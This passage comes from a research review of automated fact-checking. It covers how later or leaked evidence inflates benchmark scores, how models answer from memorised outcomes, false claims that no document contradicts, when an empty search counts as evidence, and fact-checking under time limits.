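A system with an up-to-date knowledge base also needs a verdict model that responds to changes in the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, tested this with edits to Wikipedia. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits (35%) changed a fact. For each of these edits, they wrote, where possible, one claim that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports.

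In one example, an editor raised the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Prius sold fewer than five million units went from supported to refuted. Other edits corrected a page although nothing in the world had changed. One replaced the statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one that calls this a superstition. Schuster and colleagues also had annotators rewrite evidence sentences for FEVER claims so that the correct verdict reversed. A model that relies on its memory would get these cases wrong.

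A classifier trained on FEVER labelled 95% of FEVER's own test pairs correctly, but only 55% of the pairs from real Wikipedia edits. Adding the new data, VitaminC, to its training raised its accuracy on the Wikipedia pairs to 86%. When the evidence for a FEVER claim changed so that the verdict should change too, the classifier trained only on FEVER changed its answer in 56% of cases, and the one also trained on VitaminC did so in 86%. In the other 44% of cases, updating the knowledge base would not have changed the FEVER-only classifier's verdict.

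Schuster and colleagues gave the classifiers the right sentence each time, so the test does not show whether a search would return the newer of two versions. The classifiers are also far weaker than current models. Researchers still use the data because a small edit to the evidence can reverse the verdict. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) took 5,227 pairs from the data in which the same claim gets opposite labels only because a number in the evidence changed.

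Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to recognise which edits change a fact, and it reached a macro F1 of 83. The operator of a fact-checking system could use such a model to decide which old verdicts to recheck.

### The age of medical evidence

Medical knowledge changes as researchers run better trials. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval*, tested whether newer abstracts lead to better answers. They again searched PubMed abstracts for evidence on the HealthFC questions whose answer is yes or no. A classifier gave a verdict for each abstract, and the majority verdict became the answer. They then repeated the test without abstracts older than a given year.

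| Oldest abstracts allowed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 50.0 |
| 2000 | 51.8 |
| 2010 | 52.8 |
| 2015 | 53.9 |
| 2018 | 57.9 |
| 2020 | 58.7 |

Tossing a coin would score about 49, so the full range of abstracts helped the system almost not at all, and recent ones helped somewhat more. The ginkgo question is an example of how this can happen. The collection contains both the misleading 1998 abstract and a 2018 review, which concludes that ginkgo probably does not reduce the severity of tinnitus.

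However, part of the improvement may not come from the abstracts' age. Discarding old abstracts leaves fewer to vote, and in the same study using fewer abstracts gave better results regardless of age. Macro F1 was 44.6 with the 100 best matches, 53.1 with ten and 62.9 with only the best match, which is higher than any score in the table. Vladika and Matthes also point out that HealthFC's answers rest on recent research, so recent abstracts were more likely to agree with those answers. The abstracts that led to correct verdicts were only about three years newer on average than those that led to wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped widely.

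A filter like this works on PubMed because every abstract has a publication date. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that Wikipedia and fact-checking sites often don't date individual sentences, so it is hard to tell when a statement was written.

### Search engines' date filters

Many researchers use a search engine's date filter to keep later pages out of a test. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, examined the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes are now known. For each question, they retrieved about 100 pages with the filter set to before the day the question opened. A language model rated how much information from after that day each page contained. Its rating matched the human one on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were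 by one level.

About a third of the pages from each search engine contained later information. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome. For 41% and 55%, at least one page gave the answer. El Lahib and colleagues found four causes:

- Websites update old pages. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
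- Websites show links to new articles beside old ones. A 2016 article appeared next to a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages have the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A missing event can give away the answer. A CNN timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggests the answer to whether there would be one by 2024.

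El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. They picked these questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect on all questions would be smaller.

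Forecasting is an extreme case because no page from before the cut-off can report the outcome. In fact-checking, many claims concern past events, which earlier pages can settle. But a fact-checker's article on a claim always appears after the claim. El Lahib and colleagues list AVeriTeC among the projects that relied on the same kind of date restriction.

### The date error in AVeriTeC's 2024 competition

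In 2024, AVeriTeC's organisers ran a competition in which entrants were given a knowledge store. They added 1,215 newer claims to the original 1,000 test claims. Because of an error with date formats, the store included pages published after some of the new claims, including fact-checkers' own articles on them (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

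The organisers scored each system by the share of claims for which it gave a correct verdict and evidence sufficiently similar to the annotators'. The average score was 0.27 on the original claims and 0.30 on the new ones, and the systems ranked in roughly the same order on both. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of entrants, partly because one system that searched Google instead of the store also did slightly better on the new claims.

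The scores of individual systems suggest a larger effect. Of the 15 systems that teams described, the three that searched Google changed by +0.02, −0.03 and −0.01 between the two sets. The 12 that used the store gained 0.05 on average, and two of them gained 0.10. Three systems are too few to prove that the later pages caused the difference, but scores on the new claims with the original store are probably somewhat too high. Schlichtkrull and colleagues have since released a corrected version of the store.

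The organisers also collected the store's pages partly by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, which no fact-checker would have. They considered this necessary to ensure the store contained good evidence.

### The same claims with and without later evidence

Lu and Setiawan measured how much fact-checking on AVeriTeC benefits from later pages. The benchmark does not record when each page appeared, so they looked for a date for each of 5,565 pieces of evidence, trying the most reliable kind of date first.

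| Best available date | Share of evidence |
|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's code | 28.8% |
| Another date in the page's code | 1.7% |
| Only the date of a copy in the Internet Archive | 40.5% |
| None | 19.4% |

An archive copy made before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a later copy doesn't show whether it did, because the page could be much older than the copy. Of the 2,232 pieces of evidence with a date from the page itself or its address, 419 (19%) were later than the claim.

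Lu and Setiawan then gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, 2,513 claims and asked whether each was supported or refuted. For each claim, the model received up to five pieces of evidence, chosen for their similarity to the claim. In one run, they allowed only evidence that they could date to the day of the claim or earlier. In the other, they allowed all the evidence.

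| Claims | Number | Accuracy, claim-time evidence | Accuracy, all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no dated claim-time evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| With some | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The 6.3-point gap overstates the benefit of hindsight because most of it comes from the 54% of claims in the first row. For these claims, the date rule left the model with no evidence, so the row compares answering with evidence to answering from memory. Only the second row compares two sets of evidence, and Lu and Setiawan treat its 3.1-point gap as an upper limit on hindsight in the strict sense.

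The 3.1-point gap applies only to the 46% of claims in the second row, so it contributes 0.46 × 3.1, or about 1.4 points, to the overall gap of 6.3. The other claims contribute 0.54 × 9.0, or about 4.9 points.

Missing dates may account for part of even the smaller figure. Of the evidence the model read in the unrestricted run, 7.7% was definitely later than the claim. Another 40.1% came from pages with only a later archive copy, and 20.2% had no date. Many pages in these last two groups probably predate the claim, since the annotators were looking for pages that did. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 9.0-point gap comes from evidence that did not exist yet and how much from evidence that nobody could date.

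The same comparison on 5,537 claims from QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims that involve numbers, gave a gap of 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the evidence in the unrestricted run, 91% also met the date rule, and 70% of the claims had exactly the same evidence in both runs. Later evidence can raise scores only if a benchmark contains enough of it. In some older datasets, the later evidence included the fact-checker's own article, with the verdict.

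Later evidence can also have little effect on a system's accuracy because the system doesn't use evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of each claim and its evidence. Training and testing the classifier with all the evidence, rather than only claim-time evidence, lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point. But it relied mostly on information already stored in Qwen, and it did slightly better on AVeriTeC with no evidence.

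### Model memory

Restricting evidence by date cannot remove what a model learned in training. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B labelled 75.3% of the 2,513 AVeriTeC claims correctly. Most of the claims date from 2020 or earlier, so the model could have read in training whether they proved true.

Lu and Setiawan tested how much a model relied on memory by hiding the names in 2,554 claims and asking it for verdicts without evidence. In "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the software that hid the names wrongly labeled the disease as a person, so the claim became that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

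Hiding the names lowered overall accuracy only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but it cut recall on supported claims from 0.42 to 0.13. The model judged nearly every claim false, and always answering "refuted" on AVeriTeC would have scored 67.9%.

A claim without names is harder to check, so some drop would occur even without memory. To estimate that drop, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. They also tested Microsoft's phi-4, whose training text is more recent.

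| Model | Could it have read how most claims turned out? | Recall on supported claims, names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| phi-4 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2-XL | No | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Lu and Setiawan conclude that the drop in the two newer models is mostly due to remembered outcomes. That is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a poor control. With the names shown, it got only 60.6% of the claims right, fewer than if it had always answered "refuted", and hiding the names merely made it answer "true" more often. Its results show little about how hiding the names would affect a capable model.

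A second comparison is more convincing. Hiding the names lowered Qwen's confidence that a claim was true by an average of 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones, whereas a general shift towards "false" should have affected both groups about equally.

The test also can't distinguish remembering a claim's outcome from knowing its background. A person who knows that Russia announced a vaccine in August 2020 would also need the name of the country to confirm the claim. Such knowledge helps users of the system, but it is a problem when researchers use old claims to predict how the system will handle new ones.

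Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove remembered outcomes from the classifier's input. Reducing the input from eight numbers to two cut their measure of remembered information from 0.168 to 0.046 and macro F1 from 0.607 to 0.577.

### Evidence from before and after an event

Another solution is to test models on events that happened after their training. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) plan to add new events to *LiveFact* every month. Their first set covers 737 events in the world news of November 2025. For each event they collected separate sets of the evidence available three days before the headline, on the same day and three days after it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims, about a third each "real", "fake" and "ambiguous", and people checked them.

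The models read only the titles, sources and dates of web pages. This limits what they can learn but also makes it less likely that updated text on an old page reveals the outcome.

Xu and colleagues scored each answer twice, against the final label and against the label that the evidence justified at the time. That second label was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims three days before the headline, 36% on the day and 34% three days after. The table shows six of the 18 models tested. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts and does not come from the study.

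| Model | Accuracy on final label, 3 days before | Accuracy on final label, 3 days after | Accuracy on justified label, 3 days before | Macro F1 on justified label, 3 days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 71.9 | 82.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40.7 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
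| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 44.9 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 33.5 |
| "Ambiguous" for every claim | about 34 | about 34 | 84.2 | 30.5 |

Nearly all the improvement on the final labels came by the day of the headline. Qwen3-235B, the model with the best average, went from 52.3% three days before the headline to 79.8% on the day and 82.1% three days after. The events were major world news and received plenty of coverage within hours. Evidence on a local or specialised claim would probably take longer to appear.

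The fourth and fifth columns show whether a model recognises when the evidence is insufficient. Three days before the headline, Llama 3.3 usually answered "real" or "fake" anyway and gave the justified label for only 23.7% of the claims. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro F1, so it recognised missing evidence and also identified a fair number of the claims that the evidence could already settle. Macro F1 is the better measure here because no model beat the 84.2% accuracy of always answering "ambiguous".

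Xu and colleagues describe the small Llama 3.1 as aware of uncertainty because it scored much higher on the justified labels than on the final ones. But three days after the headline, when the evidence could settle most claims, it was right on only half of them. Its caution may partly be a tendency to answer "ambiguous" regardless of the evidence.

LiveFact also tests whether a model is answering from memory by replacing real names with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", in both the claim and the evidence. Unlike hiding the names, this leaves the evidence as conclusive as before, so a model that uses it should give the same answer. A model that changes its answer was relying on something it knew about the real name.

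### Recent claims with live web search

*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from Community Notes that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. The notes had been rated helpful by users and covered politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.5 turned each post and its note into separate claims, labelled false if the note corrected them and true if it supported them. The most recent 3,578 of the resulting 15,992 claims served as the test. The labels matched an independent check in 90.3% of audited cases.

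Singh and colleagues tested ten models. Three of them could also search the web, and in one version of the test they received the links that the note's writers had cited. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | No search | No search, with reasoning | Web search | Web search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
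| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

Without reasoning or search, GPT-5-nano did no better than the 38.6 that always answering "true" would score. Every model without web search scored below all three models with it. The best of the seven models that could not search, Aya-Expanse-32B, reached 69.9. Results also varied by language and subject. GPT-5-nano with web search scored 83.6 on Japanese finance and 59.5 on French finance.

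Adding the note's links to an ordinary web search improved the results of GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.3 by only one and a half to two points and made no significant difference to Gemini's. With the links, GPT-5-nano cited more pages, while Grok cited fewer, down from 21.9 per claim to 13.9. Both cited many more of the sites that the note writers used, but Gemini's choice of sites hardly changed.

These scores do not show how well the models would have done when the claims were new. Singh and colleagues gave the models the date of each claim but let them search the live web in 2026, when news reports, fact-checks and the notes were already online. They acknowledge that once a helpful note exists, most of the work of checking the claim is done. The gain from web search therefore comes both from access to facts the model never learned and from access to corrections that people published later. Testing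 the same model before and after a fact-check appears can separate these effects.

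## How fact-checkers refute claims that no document contradicts

One sentence of Wikipedia refutes the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, contrast this claim with the claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine could mean killing half a million sharks. News organisations would probably report the shark claim if it were true, but because it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production will not kill sharks, and a search for a contradicting text finds nothing.

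PolitiFact refuted the claim by looking at why people believed it. The claim wrongly assumed that the vaccines would contain squalene, an oil found in shark livers.

Glockner and colleagues argue that many false claims have no document contradicting them. Rumours spread when people want information that credible sources have not yet supplied, so a knowledge base has no counter-evidence at that point. Fact-checkers create the counter-evidence when they publish their article, which is too late for a system that has to judge a new claim.

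### Four ways to refute a claim

To measure how common the problem is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes. Half the claims dated from before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 that depended on things such as scam websites, impostor messages or doctored images, and identified the main strategy fact-checkers used against each of the other 75.

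| Strategy | Claims | Share | Example of a claim and its refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% | "Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus": a transcript shows an interviewer asking him |
| Local counter-evidence | 35 | 46.7% | The Biden administration will start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022: the tax legislation behind the claim does not support it |
| Non-credible source | 14 | 18.7% | A terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin: the story came from a satirical article |
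| No supporting evidence | 5 | 6.7% | India's central bank has banned 2,000-rupee notes: its website has no such announcement |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% | – |

The rupee example comes from AVeriTeC's guidelines, and the others from Glockner and colleagues.

Global counter-evidence makes it impossible for the claim to be true, no matter who made it or why. Local counter-evidence refutes only the reasoning behind the claim, so a checker must know that the claimant relied on that reasoning. Similarly, a checker who rejects a claim because its source is not credible must know that the claimant relied on that source. Glockner and colleagues call this link between the evidence and the claimant's reason the "source guarantee". Fact-checkers needed it for 49 of the 75 claims (65%).

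It can be hard to tell from a claim which strategy will work. Official statistics ought to settle the claim that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate, but the fact-checkers found no comparable statistics. They refuted the claim because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency.

Even global counter-evidence is seldom found in a single sentence. For example, Donald Trump said that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" until he raised it when announcing his run for president. To refute this, a checker has to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after that date.

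### Why the claim's wording is not enough

One false claim described a protest against gas extraction in the Netherlands as a protest against COVID-19 measures. A news report on the gas protest does not contradict the claim, because the country could have had both protests. The report refutes the claim only if the checker knows that the report and the claim describe the same event.

Similarly, the absence of spying from the text of a tax law does not prove that the government will not spy. A search using the words of the shark claim may not even return a page about squalene, because the claim does not contain that word.

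Glockner and colleagues describe a circular problem for a system that has only the text of the claim. To show that the claim is false, the system needs the source that the claim distorts, but it can't recognise a document as that source without already knowing that the claim is false. Journalists avoid this problem by using context. They ask "How do you know that?", look at what the claimant linked to, and follow posts from one platform to another.

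The problem is less circular than this suggests, because a person can ask why people believe a claim without knowing whether it is true. A language model that knows some vaccines contain squalene can guess the premise of the shark claim and search for that premise instead. The guess still needs confirming, because the claimant may have had another reason.

A trusted knowledge base usually excludes satirical sites and social media posts, but a checker must often trace a rumour to such pages. Adding more reliable texts would not fill this gap.

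### How far to trust the counts

The figures are imprecise because they come from only 75 claims. If the claims were a random sample, the share that needs the source guarantee could be about 54% to 75%, and the share refuted by global counter-evidence about 18% to 38%. Of the 39 older claims, 28 needed the source guarantee, compared with 21 of the 36 newer ones.

The coding also required judgement, since fact-checkers often combine strategies. In a pilot, two authors agreed on nine of ten claims, which is encouraging, but ten claims are too few to show how consistent the full coding was.

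Both sites are American and work in English, mostly on countries with plentiful official records. Glockner and colleagues warn that fact-checkers elsewhere may use other strategies. AVeriTeC has broader coverage, including hundreds of claims about India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its annotators recorded that fact-checkers used written evidence for 79% to 89% of claims, depending on the part of the dataset. They did not record whether a checker had to connect that evidence to the claimant, so AVeriTeC can't be used to test the 65% figure.

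A more serious limitation is that the analysis shows how fact-checkers refuted each claim, not whether other evidence existed. Journalists may explain where a rumour came from because this is persuasive, even when they could also contradict the rumour directly. Obama's family is well documented, for instance, so a patient search might have refuted the claim about the cousin without the satirical article. The 65% therefore probably overstates the share of these 75 claims that a search for contradicting texts would miss.

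### Verdicts hidden in the evidence

Older benchmarks made the problem hard to see because their evidence often contained the answer. MultiFC, released in 2019, collects real claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Its evidence is the previews Google returned for each claim, many of which came from fact-checks or pages repeating them.

Glockner and colleagues searched the previews of 16,244 false or misleading claims for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale words such as "hoax". They found leaked evidence for about 70% of the claims. They checked 100 of these by hand and confirmed 97. They also read the previews for 100 claims where the automatic search had found no leak, and found leaks for 32. Together, these figures suggest that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence.

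The second sample consisted of 100 claims for which the automatic search found no fact-check. Only 15 of them had refuting evidence that was not leaked. For 40 claims, the previews contained text that supported the falsehood, and for 35 of these the text was misinformation. A system that counted supporting and opposing pages would often have judged the false claim true.

To test the effect on software, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings. The table shows the percentage of 2,717 test claims for which it predicted the rating correctly.

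| Input | All claims | Claims with detected leaks | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and previews | 51.9 | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Previews only | 51.3 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The model did almost as well when it wasn't given the claim, so it was largely recognising signs of the verdict in the previews. A stronger model would probably do better on claims whose previews don't leak the verdict, but it could also make better use of the leaks.

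Many other datasets have problems similar to MultiFC's. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets. In six, the false claims were artificial or came from rewritten search queries, so counter-evidence was likely to exist. The other ten contained real misinformation, but none had evidence that was both sufficient for the verdict and free of leaks. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports similar clues to the verdict in two more datasets built from fact-checking sites, L++ and RU22fact.

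### AVeriTeC's answer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC partly in response to this criticism. One annotator broke each fact-check into questions, answered them using pages older than the claim, as far as Google's dates allowed, and gave a verdict. A second annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, gave a verdict based only on the questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, as they did for about a quarter of the claims, new annotators repeated the work. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed.

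Except where later pages were included by mistake, these rules ensure that a person could reach the verdict from evidence available at the time. They do not provide a source guarantee, but the dataset names the speaker, so a system can investigate why that person made the claim. Discarding disputed claims may have removed some of the hardest ones.

A system still has to generate the right questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims for which their software had searched Google, using the claim and questions from a language model as queries. The results included useful evidence for nine of the claims. Searching with the annotators' questions would have found such evidence for 16, but the annotators had read the fact-check before writing their questions, so they already knew what to look for.

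The language model was a small one from 2022, and current models write better questions. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found that an agent that searches repeatedly did better on AVeriTeC than a single search, but still far worse than is possible with the annotators' evidence.

### Software that traces a claim

*Multi-agent Systems for Misinformation Lifecycle* (2025) proposes an agent that identifies a claim's original source from publication dates and text similarity. This suits a rumour that people copy almost word for word. It would help less with the claim about sharks, because a page about squalene barely resembles that claim, and many web pages have wrong dates or none.

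An agent that skips this step can mistake a repeated claim for a confirmed one. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests research agents, which search for information and write up an answer, on sets of pages that all derive from one weak source. Some agents treated the pages as independent evidence, although several strong and inexpensive models did not.

Finding a claim's origin is useful only if the system treats it as grounds for a verdict. The judge model of Pavlíček and colleagues abstained on some claims that came from satirical or fake news sites, and the safety rule for reported statements made this worse. Under the rule, only an explicit denial counted as a refutation, so a satirical origin was not enough. On AVeriTeC, the rule changed ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest telling the judge explicitly which inferences it may draw.

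Fact-checkers also weigh how reliable a source is. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), automated fact-checking has traditionally left this step out, even though researchers have built classifiers that score websites for bias and accuracy.

A claim can also distort a credible source. The group behind the shark example has since studied claims that misrepresent real scientific publications, in *Missci* (2024) and *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024). In the second paper, a model reads the claim and passages from the publication, states the hidden assumption that would make the claim follow, and picks the matching fallacy from a list. This automates the reasoning a checker does after tracing the claim to its source. The model receives the right publication, so the paper does not show whether software could find it.

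Once a fact-checker has traced a rumour, other systems can reuse the result for later variants of the same claim, as Sahitaj and colleagues propose. This helps with recurring rumours but not with the first appearance of a new one.

### When silence is evidence

Fact-checkers refuted five of the 75 claims because they found no trusted evidence for them. Two automated systems treat such claims in opposite ways. A checking prompt in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tells a model to label a document as misinformation if neither the model's memory nor a web search corroborates the document's central claim. Saeed and Razniewski instead told their model that evidence cannot refute a claim it does not mention, because models without this rule tend to treat a missing mention as a contradiction and so call too many claims false.

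Both rules are too simple, because the meaning of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and d the probability that the search would find support if the claim were true. If the search never finds support for a false claim, then after an empty search

probability that the claim is true = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

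For a claim that is as likely to be true as false, p is 0.5. If d is 0.95, an empty search lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 5%. If d is 0.2, the probability falls only to about 44%.

The value of d is the product of the probabilities that somebody published the information, that the knowledge base holds the text, and that the search finds it. For illustration, suppose these are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 for a major event. Then d is 0.71, and an empty search still leaves a 22% chance that the event happened. If the event took place last week and the knowledge base was last updated a month ago, d is zero and an empty search is no evidence either way. A system can therefore draw conclusions from an empty search only if its texts are broad, current and easy to search.

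AVeriTeC's guidelines apply the same idea informally:

- **Banknotes:** The annotators could mark the claim about rupee notes as refuted because the central bank publishes all its official announcements on its website.
- **An internet shutdown:** For a claim that India's government had announced one, the right label was "not enough evidence". The official channels did not publish in English, so the annotator could have missed the announcement.
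- **A curfew:** The claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence also got "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier one might not be online.
- **Quotations:** If an annotator can find other things a person has said, ideally on the same subject, but no trace of the quotation or a paraphrase, the label can be "refuted". If there is nothing about the person at all, it should be "not enough evidence".

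The guidelines also allow "refuted" for "Shakira is Canadian", because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would very probably have been mentioned. FEVER's guidelines call for "not enough information" on the same claim. A system could therefore give the same answer on both benchmarks and be marked wrong on one. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found the boundary between these two labels ambiguous in all four of its datasets.

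*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when the absence of information justifies answering "no". In one example, a model is asked whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title, and is shown a list of titles that don't contain it. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the correct answer is "no". If it includes only the top 20 search results, or only the papers from the main track, the correct answer is "unknown".

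The test used 2,500 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in how complete the evidence was. The table shows how often three fairly small models made each mistake, first with a plain question and then with an explanation of the rule and step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Wrong "no", plain question | Wrong "no", rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", plain question | Wrong "unknown", rule and reasoning |
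|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete, recognising this in at most 28% of cases under the four main prompts. Automated fact-checkers may make the same mistake with a page of search results, which looks much like a complete list but never is one. The study did not include larger models, which may do better.

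Classifiers can also learn to recognise missing evidence without learning to recognise insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained classifiers on scientific claims and varied the evidence paired with the label "not enough information". For one classifier, that evidence was always a fixed marker meaning "no evidence". It recognised the marker perfectly, but failed on all 54 test cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, mostly answering "supported". A classifier trained on closely related passages recognised 69% of these cases. Cases with related evidence are the more realistic test, since a search for a new rumour usually returns something on the subject.

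### False articles written by language models

A fact-checker can usually find the source of a human rumour, but an article invented by a language model may have none. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how hard such articles are to check. They tried seven ways of getting each of seven language models to write misinformation on 60 topics, both by inventing an article and by distorting a real one. This gave 5,880 attempts, some of which the models refused.

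Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- how many specific, checkable statements it contains
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources appear
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much effort it would take to verify

Two people scored 100 articles on the same scale, and their agreement with GPT-5.2 ranged from tentative to reliable by the usual standards. The scores describe how an article looks to someone deciding what to check. A separate agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then tried to verify the articles.

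The invented articles often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with fictitious experts and contacts. If an institution publishes a full staff list, a name's absence from it is good evidence that the expert is invented. Finding no trace of the name on the wider web is weaker evidence.

A system that checks each statement separately would confirm most of a distorted article. With one method, the agent found support for 83% of the statements in the distorted articles, compared with about 96% in the originals. Huang and colleagues note that some distortions can be seen only by comparing the article directly with the original, so the checker again has to trace the source.

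Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the models differ in price. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, at an assumed 2.5 cents each.

These figures are estimates of what an automated check costs, not of how often its verdicts are right. They also overstate the burden on fact-checkers, who can ignore articles that nobody reads. Even with a larger budget, some of the invented statements could be checked only by consulting experts or using non-public data, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence about whether they are true.

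## Fact-checking under a time limit

Checking one non-trivial claim by hand may take from a day to two weeks, according to *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021). Rumours spread much faster, so builders of automated systems aim for a verdict within seconds or minutes. Faster software can help a system meet that deadline by shortening the time spent searching and reading, but not if nobody has published the evidence yet.

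### The 2025 AVeriTeC competition

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe a competition in which each system had to check 1,000 claims from 2024 in an average of one minute per claim. Every system ran on the same type of rented machine, with one graphics processor (GPU) that had 23 GB of memory. The systems could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they searched a knowledge store because they could not contact outside services such as search engines. The organisers chose these rules partly because many of the best systems in 2024 relied on commercial models, and fact-checking organisations often have little money.

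Seven teams produced a working system. The score in the table is the percentage of claims for which a system gave the right verdict and found enough of the annotators' evidence.

| System | Seconds per claim | Annotators' evidence found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.67 | 47.7% | 33.17% |
| HUMANE | 29.19 | 43.0% | 27.07% |
| Yellow Flash | 31.71 | 41.0% | 25.27% |
| FZIGOT | 18.50 | 40.0% | 24.40% |
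| EFC | 7.01 | 35.2% | 20.47% |
| Checkmate | 22.73 | 33.7% | 20.43% |
| Organisers' baseline | 33.88 | 33.6% | 20.23% |
| OldJoe | 48.57 | 38.8% | 15.17% |

The slowest system won, but taking more time did not reliably lead to a better score. OldJoe was the second slowest and came last, while EFC matched the baseline in about a fifth of the time.

The one-minute limit is also less strict than it sounds, because it excluded the time needed to build search indexes and let a system finish one stage for all 1,000 claims before starting the next. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this batching is artificial, because every user would have to wait for the whole batch. A system averaging 54 seconds per claim could take almost 15 hours to deliver its first verdict.

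### How the score works

To measure the evidence, a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports:

recall = annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports / all the annotators' facts

A claim counts towards the score only if recall is above 0.5 and the verdict is right.

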